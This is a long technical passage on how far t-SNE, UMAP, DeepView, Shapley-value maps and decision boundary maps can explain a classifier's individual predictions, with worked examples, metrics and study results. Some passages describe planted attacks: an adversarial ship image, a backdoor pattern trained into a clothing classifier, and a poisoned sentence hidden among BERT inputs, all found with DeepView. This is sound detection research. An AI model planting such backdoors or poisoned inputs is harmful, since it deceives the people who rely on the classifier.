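They measured how clustered the data are with the silhouette score. For each point, the score takes the average distance to its own cluster, a, and the average distance to the nearest other cluster, b, and computes (b − a) / max(a, b). It then averages the results over all points. Scores near 1 mean compact, widely separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean little separation. If the squared distance between any two points is 1 within a cluster and 4 across two clusters, the score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to (10.20 − 10.05) / 10.20, or about 0.015, yet the possible t-SNE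 plots are the same for both data sets.

For any clustered data set, the team can construct such an "impostor" with as little separation between clusters as they like. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score anywhere between 0 and 1. They built an impostor for a well-known collection of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from that of the real cells. The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, but changes how much nearer some are than others.

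The same property makes some maps unstable. In a regular simplex, all points are equally far apart, so there are no clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that any map t-SNE can produce can also come from points arbitrarily close to a regular simplex. They made slightly altered versions of a 200-point simplex, with squared distances that differed by no more than 1% between any two versions. The resulting maps were strikingly different. This matters in practice because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

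UMAP did little better. It drew much the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, although the clusters changed position. Its maps of the altered simplexes also varied widely. This is consistent with UMAP's formula, which subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a constant added to all the unsquared distances cancels exactly. In the impostors, the constant is added to the squared distances, so it cancels only approximately.

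How far these results apply to a classifier's hidden layer depends on the layer's size. Adding a constant to every squared distance among n points requires n − 1 dimensions, so 2,000 inputs can't have an exact impostor in a layer of 64 units. When the team first reduced the data with principal component analysis (PCA), as many researchers do, the match was no longer exact, but data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps. For a small last hidden layer, the proofs show that a wide gap on the map need not mean a wide gap in latent space, but they don't show how often such a gap misleads.

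t-SNE can also reveal groups that noise would otherwise hide. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE disregards this amount. Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that t-SNE will display clusters that are separated well enough in the data. But readers make the reverse inference, from clusters on the map to clusters in the data, which these proofs don't establish.

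### Single points that spoil the map or disappear into it

A single added input can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one "poison point" at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the original points are all about equally far from each other. The average is closer to each of them than any other point is, so it takes up much of their neighbour probability and pulls them all towards it.

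Adding 220 specially constructed points to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. A single poison point affected UMAP less, but several together changed the shape of its clusters considerably. The researchers placed all these points deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary data contain similar points.

Outliers are a greater concern for explaining predictions, since the labels of unfamiliar inputs need checking most. An input's neighbour probabilities sum to one even if every other input is extremely far away. t-SNE therefore treats even an extreme outlier as a neighbour of other inputs and draws it near their dots. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large data sets, the gap between one dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however extreme the outlier is. In their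 experiments, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width, and the outlier sometimes lay among the other dots.

They also plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hides outliers. It tends to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge. So a dot inside a cluster is no evidence that the input is typical, although a dot far from all the others is a reason to doubt its label.

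*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) rates both methods as suitable for finding outliers, because people in an earlier user study by Xia and colleagues found outliers more successfully with them than with PCA. This conflicts with the result from Bergam and colleagues, but the two findings may concern different kinds of outlier. A point just outside a cluster can become easier to see when the method tightens the cluster, whereas Bergam and colleagues studied points far from all the others. Their result is more relevant to a classifier that might receive an entirely unfamiliar input.

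### Why people read the gaps anyway

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive plots to analyse data, and recorded what each paper used its plots for. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. From earlier experiments, the team concluded that both methods are suitable for identifying neighbours and clusters, but not for judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well classes are separated. PCA and similar methods are better for those judgements. Papers that used plots to identify neighbours or clusters mostly used a suitable method. Papers that used plots to judge distances or densities used a suitable method far less often, and many used t-SNE or UMAP.

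Researchers commonly judge how well classes are separated to show how a classifier tells them apart. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP can show how much classes are mixed but exaggerate the distance between them.

The review uses "misuse" to mean a mismatch between method and task. It doesn't establish that any particular paper reached a false conclusion. The team judged suitability by method alone because almost none of the papers reported their settings, which can change a map considerably. About half the uses of PCA and its closest relative were mismatched too.

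Of the papers reviewed, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. The team then interviewed 12 people who regularly use such plots, six of them visual analytics researchers and six from other fields.

- Five said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and one had used UMAP on an adviser's recommendation without checking it.
- Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise anything less familiar.
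- Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.
- Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the map looked clear or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four of the interviewees had changed settings without understanding what they did.

Choosing a map because its classes look well separated is the most damaging of these habits to an explanation. The separation is then no longer evidence about the classifier.

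The team also interviewed eight experts on these methods. Five blamed the excellent t-SNE and UMAP software, which makes alternatives seem like too much trouble. Two suggested that people prefer plots with well-separated clusters. The pattern was similar in papers published after two well-known guides to reading t-SNE and UMAP maps, from 2016 and 2019, so warnings have had little effect.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* suggests another reason. In its sample of 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, researchers often used a plot first to confirm what they already knew and then to form new hypotheses. A t-SNE map is good at showing known groups, so it easily confirms what researchers already know, but this doesn't support conclusions about the distances between those groups.

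### What one dot can show

For a single prediction, a t-SNE or UMAP map can show some of the inputs whose latent vectors are most similar to the new input's, but it can't be relied on to show all of them. In the slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma reports a proof that any method of plotting data in two dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods on almost all data sets, so a better algorithm can't remove the problem.

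The width of the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to how far apart they are in latent space, because squared distances of 1 and 2 can produce the same map as squared distances of 101 and 102.

The size of a cluster is no more reliable, because t-SNE gives each input its own width, which evens out differences in density. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) tested *t-viSNE*, an interactive tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, with 28 people, mostly researchers. The test used 699 breast cancer cases. Their t-SNE map shows the benign cases as the more spread-out cluster, although they are closer together in the original data. Half the participants used t-viSNE, which colours each dot by the original density around it, and most of them answered that the benign cluster was denser. The other half used Google's Embedding Projector, and most of them gave the opposite answer. All had watched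 a video about t-SNE beforehand. The success of the t-viSNE users is unsurprising, since the tool practically displays the answer. The other group's errors are more informative, because they show that even people with relevant training take the size of a cluster at face value.

The distance from a dot to the border between two colours is also a poor measure of how close the decision was, because t-SNE and UMAP, like PCA, don't use the output weights. In the small example network, multiplying all the last layer's weights by ten would raise the probability of class C from 0.705 to above 0.9999, but the latent vectors and the map would stay the same.

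### Trustworthiness and continuity

A map can get an input's neighbours wrong in two ways. It can show a false neighbour, a dot that is close on the plane although its latent vector is not among the closest. It can also lose a true neighbour by placing it too far away. Trustworthiness measures the first error and continuity the second. Trustworthiness here describes the map, not how much a person trusts the classifier.

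Both measures look at the k nearest neighbours of each input and penalise errors by how large they are:

Trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j false} (r_ij − k)

Continuity = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j lost} (s_ij − k)

Here r_ij is the rank of input j among i's neighbours in latent space, with 1 for the nearest, and s_ij is its rank on the plane. As long as k is less than half of n, the fraction in front scales the result so that 1 means no errors and 0 means the worst possible.

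Suppose there are 100 inputs and k is 3. The three nearest latent vectors to the new input are P, Q and R, but the three nearest dots on the map are P, Q and S. S is the sixth nearest in latent space, which gives a trustworthiness penalty of 6 − 3 = 3. R is the fifth nearest on the map, which gives a continuity penalty of 5 − 3 = 2. The worst possible penalty for one input is 285, so this input's trustworthiness is 1 − 3/285 = 0.989 and its continuity is 1 − 2/285 = 0.993. Both scores are close to the maximum of 1, even though one of the three nearest neighbours on the map is wrong.

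t-viSNE uses a simpler measure, which divides the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. Here the lists share P and Q, out of P, Q, R and S, so the overlap is 0.5. This reflects what someone looking at the three nearest dots would see. It is stricter, though, because it penalises a neighbour that has slipped from third place to fourth as much as one that has slipped to ninetieth.

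Published scores are usually averages over the whole map, and a good average can hide a badly placed dot. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues therefore let users select a group of dots and compare its neighbour overlap with the average. Their tool also shows how much each dot contributes to the Kullback-Leibler divergence that remains when the optimisation stops. In a classic data set of iris flowers, the dots that contributed most lay where two species mixed, which is where a reader might most want to rely on the map.

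The tool also helps users choose settings. It computes 500 maps with different settings, picks 25 that differ as much as possible, and shows five quality scores for each, including trustworthiness and continuity. The user can then choose whichever map looks most promising, which leaves room for the same selective choice that Jeon and colleagues found in their interviews. It would be safer to choose by the neighbour scores before colouring the dots by class.

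### Checking a single dot

The most direct way to check the neighbours on a map is to list the inputs with the nearest latent vectors, along with their distances. This takes one pass through the data and shows which neighbours on the map are also close in latent space. If the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 10.05 and the hundredth at 10.10, the choice of neighbours is nearly arbitrary, and none of them explains much. If all the distances are much larger than is usual for the training data, the input is probably unlike that data, even if its dot lies in the middle of a cluster.

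Rerunning t-SNE with different starting positions and perplexities shows whether the dot has the same neighbours each time. If it joins one class in some runs and another class in others, its position on any one map is a poor explanation. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the position is a good explanation, because an impostor data set would produce the same exaggerated clusters every time.

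PCA makes errors of a different kind. It projects the data perpendicularly onto two directions, which never puts two points farther apart than they really are. A gap in a PCA plot that keeps the original scale is therefore at least as wide in latent space. But separate groups can overlap in the plot, so the absence of a gap doesn't prove that they overlap in latent space, particularly if the two directions capture only a small part of the variance, like the 17% in Bullinaria's reading network.

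A linear classifier can test whether two groups on the map also differ in the original vectors. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) used one outside image classification, in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*. They described 38,019 simple computing machines by 420 numbers each, and in the UMAP plot, machines with a particular internal structure formed a large separate cluster. Because UMAP can create misleading patterns, they also looked at the data with PCA and trained a linear classifier on the original numbers to recognise that structure. On the standardised data, it correctly classified every machine held out from training. With randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. This control is important because, with enough dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of training points.

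This confirms that the groups differ, but not that the gap between them is as wide as it looks. To check one dot, an engineer can leave its input out of the training data, then see which side of the linear border the input falls on and how far it is from the border.

For the last hidden layer, the engineer doesn't need to train anything, because the network's final step is already a linear classifier. The engineer can print the exact distance to each decision boundary beside the dot. This isn't possible at earlier layers, where methods such as DeepView instead build the classifier's outputs into the distances they use to draw the map.

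## Maps that measure distance by the classifier's outputs

An ordinary projection arranges inputs by their differences, whether or not those differences affect the label. In photographs, much of the layout can reflect brightness. In *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) applied UMAP to CIFAR-10 photographs using ordinary distances, then predicted the classifier's label for each dot from the labels of its five nearest dots. The predictions were right 18.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten classes. On clothing images, they were right 66.1% of the time. With DeepView's distances, accuracy rose to 96.3% on the photographs and 94.8% on the clothing images.

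### How DeepView compares two inputs

DeepView leaves the drawing to UMAP and changes only the distances. To compare inputs x and y, the program divides the straight line between them into n equal steps, runs the classifier at each point p_0 to p_n along the way, and adds up the changes:

d(x, y) = Σ_{i=1..n} [(1 − λ) d_JS(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ d_S(p_{i−1}, p_i)]

Here f(p) is the classifier's list of class probabilities at point p, d_S is ordinary distance, and λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The Jensen-Shannon distance, d_JS, compares two lists of probabilities, P and Q, by way of their average, M:

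d_JS(P, Q) = √([KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)] / 2)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that t-SNE also uses. The result is 0 for identical lists and at most 0.83 with natural logarithms.

The small example network shows what the formula does. With many small steps, the distances from the example input, (1.5, 1, 4), which has the label C, are:

| Other input | Label | Ordinary distance | Output distance (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.65 |
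|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1, 4) | A | 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| (1.5, 3, 4) | C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.37 |

At λ = 0.1, the input with the same label becomes the nearer one. At 0.65, the value Schulz and colleagues used, ordinary distance still determines which input is nearer. λ can't be read as a percentage because its effect depends on the scale of the ordinary distances, and a value that suits one network may leave the outputs of another with little influence. The team tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept the largest one that didn't noticeably reduce the agreement between neighbouring dots.

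Setting λ to zero would discard too much. The vectors (1.5, 1, 4) and (2.5, 3, 6) are 3 apart in ordinary distance, but they and every point on the line between them have the same probabilities. The distance between them would therefore be zero, and the map would show them as a single dot. Including ordinary distance keeps such inputs apart.

The path matters because two inputs can have the same probabilities with another class in between. Suppose the classifier gives two photographs the same probabilities and labels both as ships, but labels the blends between them as cars. Comparing only the endpoints would give a distance of zero, while the sum along the path counts the change to car and back. This can't happen in the last layer, where a straight line between two points in the same class never leaves that class's region. It can happen in pixel space, where the points on the line are cross-faded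 photographs unlike anything in the training data, so part of the distance reflects the classifier's response to images that nobody would take. The exact definition uses the shortest path of any shape, so a straight line with fine steps can only overstate the distance.

The program has to do this for every pair of inputs. Computing the distances for a map of 600 clothing images (179,700 pairs) took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The work grows with the square of the number of inputs, so at the same rate 60,000 images would take more than ten days. Schulz and colleagues suggest that approximations like those in UMAP could reduce the computation.

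### Planted attacks

To test the map on photographs, the team plotted 300 CIFAR-10 test images for a network with 91.7% accuracy and added one adversarial image, a ship altered so that the network labelled it a car. The altered ship appeared in a small "car" area inside the ship region. Images that the program reconstructed from points in that area still looked like ships, though the network classified them as cars with up to 100% certainty. DeepView kept the altered ship near the other ships because it also takes ordinary distance between images into account, whereas a map that sorted images only by label would have put it among the cars.

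The team planted a backdoor in the network trained on clothing images by adding a small pattern to some training images of one class and changing their labels to another. This taught the network to give that label to anything with the pattern. The network was still 90% accurate on clean images, so its accuracy gave little sign of the backdoor. On the map of 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, trousers unexpectedly appeared next to bags. A closer look at that area revealed bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network had labelled as trousers.

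In both cases the researchers had planted the problem and knew there was something to find. The same is true of an experiment in *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), which applied DeepView to BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector. The researchers hid one attacked sentence, a negative review with a random web address added, among 5,000 sentences. They then searched the largest area where the map showed the classifier to be uncertain, and the fifth sentence they opened was the attacked one. A plain list of sentences sorted by the classifier's certainty might have worked as quickly, but they didn't try one. Such a list would be less help with the ship, where the network was certain and wrong.

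### Plotting reasons instead of outputs

A classifier can give two inputs the same label for different reasons, which its probabilities alone don't show. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the input's features. Suppose a classifier recognises a handwritten 7 by two features, a top bar and a slanted stem. To hide one of them, the program replaces its values with values from other images and averages the resulting predictions.

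| Visible features | Probability of a 7 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Bar only | 40% |
| Stem only | 20% |
| Both | 90% |

Revealing the bar first adds 30 points, and the stem then adds 50. Revealing the stem first adds 10, and the bar then adds 70. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is (30 + 70) / 2 = 50 for the bar and (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 for the stem. These add up to 80, the difference between the final 90% and the initial 10%. A Shapley map would start from the point (50, 30) for this image. Real images have hundreds of pixels and too many combinations to try, so programs estimate the values.

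*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) had already described this "explanation space", which groups samples that have the same output for the same reason. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, demonstrate it with simulated data. Each of their 1,500 samples had ten features, and a sample usually belonged to the third class if its first two features had opposite signs. A UMAP plot of the raw data showed no clusters. Lin and Fukuyama then trained a model made of decision trees, which was 90% accurate on new samples, and plotted its Shapley values instead. This plot showed four clusters, two of which held the third class, one for each way the signs could differ.

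Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They computed a Shapley value for each pixel, projected the results onto a plane with t-SNE, and coloured every position on the plane by the class the network gave to an image reconstructed from that position. They then counted how often an image's dot lay on the colour of its own predicted label, and compared this count with the count for maps made from the raw pixels.

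| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Map from pixels | Map from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

Watkin and colleagues describe the quality as similar or higher. It is much higher on house numbers, but on handwritten digits the share of dots on the wrong colour rises from 3.2% to 8.2%. In the four-class test, the Shapley plot separated the classes more clearly, but the finished map agreed with the classifier less often, and a large cluster of airplanes lay where the map showed other classes. Anyone choosing between the two maps by how well the clusters separated would have picked the one that agreed less with the classifier. The reconstruction step may have caused the lower agreement, since the reconstructed images hardly resembled the originals.

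Raw pixels are also a weak baseline. The network's last hidden layer already leaves out much of what doesn't affect the label, and computing its latent vectors takes one pass through the data. Estimating the Shapley values took about 5 hours for the four classes and 21 for the house numbers, although a subset of 10,000 house numbers needed only about 3 hours and scored 86.2%. Without a comparison with latent vectors, it is unclear what benefit the extra computation brings.

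The house-number map did show a pattern in how the network handled 3s and 7s. Each of these digits occupied several separate areas, divided by the same light-or-dark contrast that Rauber and colleagues had seen in all the digits. Watkin and colleagues reduced only the 3s and 7s to their edges, trained again, and gained 1.3 percentage points, twice what Rauber and colleagues had gained with the same network by filtering every digit. But filtering only the 3s and 7s requires already knowing which images they are. If the test images were filtered the same way, any edge-only image had to be a 3 or a 7, and we can learn little about the map from the gain.

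### Is the separation built in?

All these maps are open to the objection that they are circular. DeepView uses the class probabilities to calculate distances. The Shapley values for a class add up to its score minus the average score, so the score is one of the directions in the space being mapped. We should therefore expect the classes to be well separated.

Maps guided by the true labels have a similar problem. Rhodes, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration*, object that many of them exaggerate the separation between classes, and *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) warns that separating classes can conflict with preserving the structure of the data. Colange, Peltonen and colleagues (2020), in *Steering Distortions to Preserve Classes and Neighbors in Supervised Dimensionality Reduction*, give an example using 1,559 recordings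 of people saying letters of the alphabet. In the original data, the ten nearest neighbours gave the right letter for only 83.3% of recordings, because letters such as B, D, P, T and V sound alike. The score rose to 99.4% on a map made by a label-guided version of UMAP and to 100% with another method, so the maps hid confusion between letters that was still present in the data. Colange and colleagues conclude that this score can't show whether a map is trustworthy.

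The score that rose from 18.3% to 96.3% for DeepView is the same kind of measure, but it uses the classifier's labels. It is therefore a fair test of whether the map reflects the predictions, but it doesn't test whether they are right. Roberts and colleagues' results show the difference. They compared a "frozen" BERT, in which only the final classifying layers were trained on the task, with a fine-tuned one, in which the whole network was. The last two columns give the share of dots whose predicted label differs from the one suggested by their five nearest dots.

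| Network and task | Classifier's accuracy | Ordinary distance only (λ = 1) | With some output distance (λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, positive or negative sentence | 80% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Frozen, how two sentences relate | 47% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuned, positive or negative sentence | 92% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned, how two sentences relate | 84% | 4.4% | 4.8% |

The frozen network misclassified one sentence in five on the first task, but its map at λ = 0.8 separated the predicted labels perfectly. On the second task it was wrong more than half the time, but over 90% of the dots still matched their neighbours. A classifier that gave every input the same label would also get a perfect score.

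For someone who wants one label explained, the objection is therefore largely correct. A dot deep inside the "positive" cluster shows that the classifier labelled the sentence positive with some confidence, which the classifier's output probability already showed. If the label is wrong, the dot joins the wrong cluster and the label looks just as well supported. The map can also hide the classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. If a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, and every cow in the data stands on grass, its map looks exactly like that of a network that recognises the cows themselves.

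### Telling a sound map from a tidy one

The objection is weaker when the dots are coloured by true class, because the true classes don't affect the distances. Errors then appear as dots whose colour differs from their neighbours'. This revealed the backdoor, because the misplaced dots were bags that the classifier had labelled as trousers. The map showed these bags only because it included the 20 images with the pattern.

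A dot of the wrong colour can also be a mislabelled input, and someone has to look at the image to tell. Checking for mislabelled inputs this way works best on inputs that the classifier didn't train on, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict it, and the dot will blend in with the wrong class. Lin and Fukuyama avoid this by computing each sample's Shapley values with a model trained on other samples, but the map then describes several models instead of the one in use.

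Inputs with similar probabilities tend to end up close together, especially if λ is small, so borderline inputs are easier to find than on an ordinary UMAP map. The width of a gap still means little, because UMAP produces the final map.

Redrawing the map at λ = 1, which uses only ordinary distance, shows how much of the separation between classes comes from the latent vectors and how much from the output distance. For the fine-tuned networks, the classes were already apart at λ = 1, so DeepView added almost nothing. For the frozen network on positive and negative sentences, nearly all the separation came from the output distance. This doesn't show whether the labels are right, since a network can also widely separate points it misclassifies.

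To check the network's label for one dot, an engineer needs inputs with known labels that were not used in training. The engineer can then count how many of those inputs near the dot the network labelled correctly. If it got only 12 of 20 right, there is reason to doubt its label for the dot, even if the cluster looks tidy.

Even this count can't reveal a cue that always accompanies the class, because a network that relies on the cue will still be right every time. The engineer has to find or make images that contain only one of the two, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. If the empty meadow appears among the cows on the map, the network was relying on the grass.

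## Decision maps: colouring the space between the points

Testing a classifier on a picture of an empty meadow shows how it treats one more input, but most of the scatterplot stays blank, and readers have to guess which labels the classifier would give there. A decision map fills in the blank space by assigning an input to every pixel of the plane and colouring the pixel by the class the classifier gives that input.

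Nellas and colleagues could colour the plane directly because their networks compressed each image to two numbers, so every position on the plane was a latent vector. When latent vectors have 64 numbers, countless vectors could correspond to the same position, and the program has to pick one using a rule called the inverse projection. Much of what a decision map shows depends on this rule.

### How a program draws the map

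Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, sets out the procedure that the main methods share:

1. Train the classifier.
2. Project a set of data points, usually the training data, onto the plane.
3. Learn an inverse projection from these points, since both their positions on the plane and their original vectors are known.
4. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane and use the inverse projection to assign a vector to each pixel.
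5. Run the classifier on every assigned vector.
6. Colour each pixel by the predicted class, and darken it where the classifier is less certain.

A map of 300 by 300 pixels needs 90,000 vectors, and the program generates nearly all of them. Most published maps use raw inputs, such as image pixels or measurements. To map a latent space instead, the program projects latent vectors and runs the generated ones through only the remaining layers of the network.

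Suppose nearly all the training vectors in the small example network have a third value close to 4. An inverse projection might then assign the latent vector (u, v, 4) to the position (u, v). The logits there are 2u + 4 for A, v + 4 for B and 8 for C, so C wins where u is below 2 and v below 4. Outside that rectangle, A wins if 2u is larger than v, and B wins if 2u is smaller. The dot for the example input, (1.5, 1, 4), is at (1.5, 1), inside C's region and 0.5 from the border with A.

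### Reading one prediction

To read a prediction from the map, the reader finds the dot, notes the colour beneath it and looks for the nearest border. In the example, the colour gives the label C, and the border suggests that A was the closest competitor. The border also shows that raising the first unit above 2 would have changed the label. All of this is correct, because the inverse projection happens to assign the example's own latent vector to its pixel.

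The vector (1.5, 1, 2) lands on the same pixel, since the projection drops the third value. The classifier labels this vector A, but the pixel has C's colour because its colour comes from the vector (1.5, 1, 4). Anyone who read this input's label from the background would get it wrong. Colouring the dot itself by its predicted label makes the mismatch visible.

The distance to a border is even less reliable. On the map, the example is 0.5 from A's region and 3 from B's, but the true distances in latent space are 0.45 and 2.12. The map's distances are longer because it holds the third unit at 4, while the shortest path out of C's region lowers that unit. A flat map drawn to scale could therefore overstate the distance to a border but never understate it.

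Real maps are not drawn to scale, so they can err either way. Neighbouring pixels may stand for almost identical inputs in one part of the map and very different ones in another. *UnProjection*, a 2021 paper by Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, uses a gradient map to show this. For each pixel p, it measures how fast the assigned vector P⁻¹(p) changes:

G(p) = √(‖G_x‖² + ‖G_y‖²)

G_x is half the difference between the vectors assigned to the pixels to the right and left of p, and G_y is half the same difference for the pixels above and below. If G is 0.01 all the way from a pixel to a border ten pixels away, the border is at most about 0.1 away in the original space. If G is 0.1, it could be as much as 1 away.

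Wang also measured distances to the borders directly, using the DeepFool algorithm to estimate the smallest change to each pixel's assigned input that would alter the label. Pixels close to a border on the map mostly needed only a small change, as expected. But some maps of digits, clothing and smartphone motion data also had whole regions without data points where a small change was enough, even in the middle. A reader would assume that a decision deep inside one of these regions was safe. For a single prediction, running DeepFool on the input itself is safer than reading the map.

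Distances on a decision map are tempting to interpret, as a case study from geology shows. The trace elements in pyrite vary with how the ore formed, and Wang trained a classifier to use them to sort samples into six kinds of deposit. It was 91% accurate on test samples, and the map's colour under the dot matched the classifier's label for 90% of them. Samples from the Zaozigou gold deposit fell mainly in the region for orogenic deposits, closer to the Carlin-type region than to those for deposits formed by magma. Wang concluded that Zaozigou has more in common with Carlin-type deposits than with those formed by magma. A separate dating study of the site supports this, but distances on the map are weak evidence by themselves.

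Wang then recoloured the same map by the amount of one element at a time. Nickel above 1,000 parts per million coincided with the region for nickel-copper deposits, and nickel below 1 part per million with the region for porphyry deposits. This comes closer to explaining a classification than a coloured region does, because a geologist can compare the nickel levels with what is known about the ore. The method works only when the coordinates mean something to the reader, so recolouring a map of latent vectors by the value of the third unit would explain little.

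### DBM and SDBM

The first decision boundary maps, or DBMs, used an inverse projection called iLAMP, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the data points whose dots lie nearby. iLAMP was slow, and as Grosu recounts in *Computing Fast and Accurate Decision Boundary Maps*, researchers replaced it with a neural network called NNInv. NNInv learns to take a dot's two coordinates and output the data vector it represents. After training, it outputs a vector for any position, including those with no dot nearby. It can invert any projection, even t-SNE.

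Because the user can choose the projection, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) tested 28 projections with four classifiers in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*. They began with photographs of T-shirts and ankle boots. A flat border can separate these two classes, and all four classifiers told them apart almost perfectly, so a good map should show two compact regions with a simple border. Several projections failed this easy test, while t-SNE and UMAP were among the five that did best.

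With ten kinds of clothing, the maps of all five filled with small islands of colour. Rodrigues and colleagues give three possible explanations for an island: similar inputs may belong to different classes, the classifier may have made a mistake, or the projection may have put a point in the wrong place. They marked the misclassified images on the map. An island around a mark shows roughly how far the mistake extends to similar inputs. An island without a mark may be either a real distinction or a projection error, and the map alone can't show which.

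Their remedy was to remove badly projected points, which cleared away many spurious islands and smoothed the borders. Removing these points is risky when the goal is to explain individual predictions. A point may project badly because the input is unusual, and unusual inputs are often the ones whose labels need explaining.

SDBM, or supervised decision boundary maps, learns the projection and its inverse together. Like Nellas and colleagues' two-number network, it is trained both to rebuild the input and to predict a class, which pushes the classes apart on the plane. The classes can be the true labels or groups found by a clustering program. SDBM's borders are usually smoother than DBM's, but the user can no longer choose the projection. The gaps between its clusters are also partly a product of training, so they can be criticised as circular, like those in other label-guided maps. The background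 colours still come from the classifier being explained.

### The 2023 comparison

Researchers had judged most of these maps by eye until *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) measured them. The paper compared DBM, SDBM and DeepView. DBM used UMAP with NNInv, while DeepView arranges the dots partly by the classifier's outputs.

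| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Map accuracy | Share of dots on the colour of their true class |
| Data consistency | Share of dots on the colour of their predicted class |
| Map consistency | Share of pixels whose assigned input keeps its label when the program projects it and inverts it again |
| Class stability | How many of these round trips, up to ten, a pixel's label survives |
| Smoothness | How little the assigned input changes from pixel to pixel |

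Data consistency matters most for explaining a prediction:

Data consistency = (number of inputs x with f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

Here f is the classifier and P is the projection. In the small network, (1.5, 1, 4) passes this test and (1.5, 1, 2) fails it.

The round-trip measures are less informative about the classifier. A high score means that the projection and its inverse agree, which they can do even when the map leaves out most of the classifier's behaviour. In the small network, every pixel's vector (u, v, 4) projects back to exactly (u, v), so map consistency and class stability are both perfect, but the map never shows what happens when the third unit changes.

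The team used one synthetic data set and four real ones. They trained four classifiers on 5,000 samples from each real set: logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and a support vector machine. No method was best in all cases, and DeepView failed to run with the support vector machine on the real data.

| Data | Numbers per sample | Classes | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone motion | 561 | 6 | SDBM and DeepView, about equal |
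| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | DBM |
| Clothing | 784 | 10 | SDBM |
| News reports | 5,000 | 6 | DeepView |

DBM did best on digits although it uses no labels, but it failed on the news reports. On clothing, DeepView was comparable to SDBM at the data points but much worse on the pixels between them. Results at the points are therefore weak evidence about the rest of a map. This is even clearer with the synthetic data, which had five well-separated groups in 100 dimensions. All three methods had perfect scores on the test points, but class stability was 0.99 for DBM and DeepView and only 0.80 for SDBM.

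Decision maps were often least dependable in the blank parts of the plot, which they are meant to fill. DBM drew islands that contained no data, and many pixels there changed label after a single round trip. In the motion data, the inputs assigned to one such region were far from anything in the training set. Regions near dots can be unreliable too. In SDBM's clothing map, the inputs assigned to a region on the right were far from the training data, even though a cluster of dots lay on top of it.

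The methods differed more clearly in speed than in quality. SDBM took less than ten seconds on average to learn its projection and inverse. DeepView took more than 2.7 hours with a support vector machine and 5,000 samples of 500 numbers each, and it could not produce maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels.

Wang, Machado and Telea use these results to advise readers on choosing a method. They recommend DBM for users who need a particular projection. Others should rule out DeepView if they have a lot of data and little time, or if they want smooth borders. They should then compare the remaining methods by classifier accuracy, map accuracy and data consistency, and use the more detailed maps of stability and distance to decide which areas to trust. This order suits an engineer who wants an overview, but someone examining a single prediction should put data consistency before smoothness, because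 smooth borders don't help if the map shows the wrong colour at that point.

### A surface in a space of many dimensions

The 2023 comparison also included an experiment on three-dimensional data, where researchers can see what a decision map covers. The team made six clusters of points, drew a map with each method, and plotted the point assigned to each pixel in the original space. With all three methods, these points formed a thin, curved surface close to the data.

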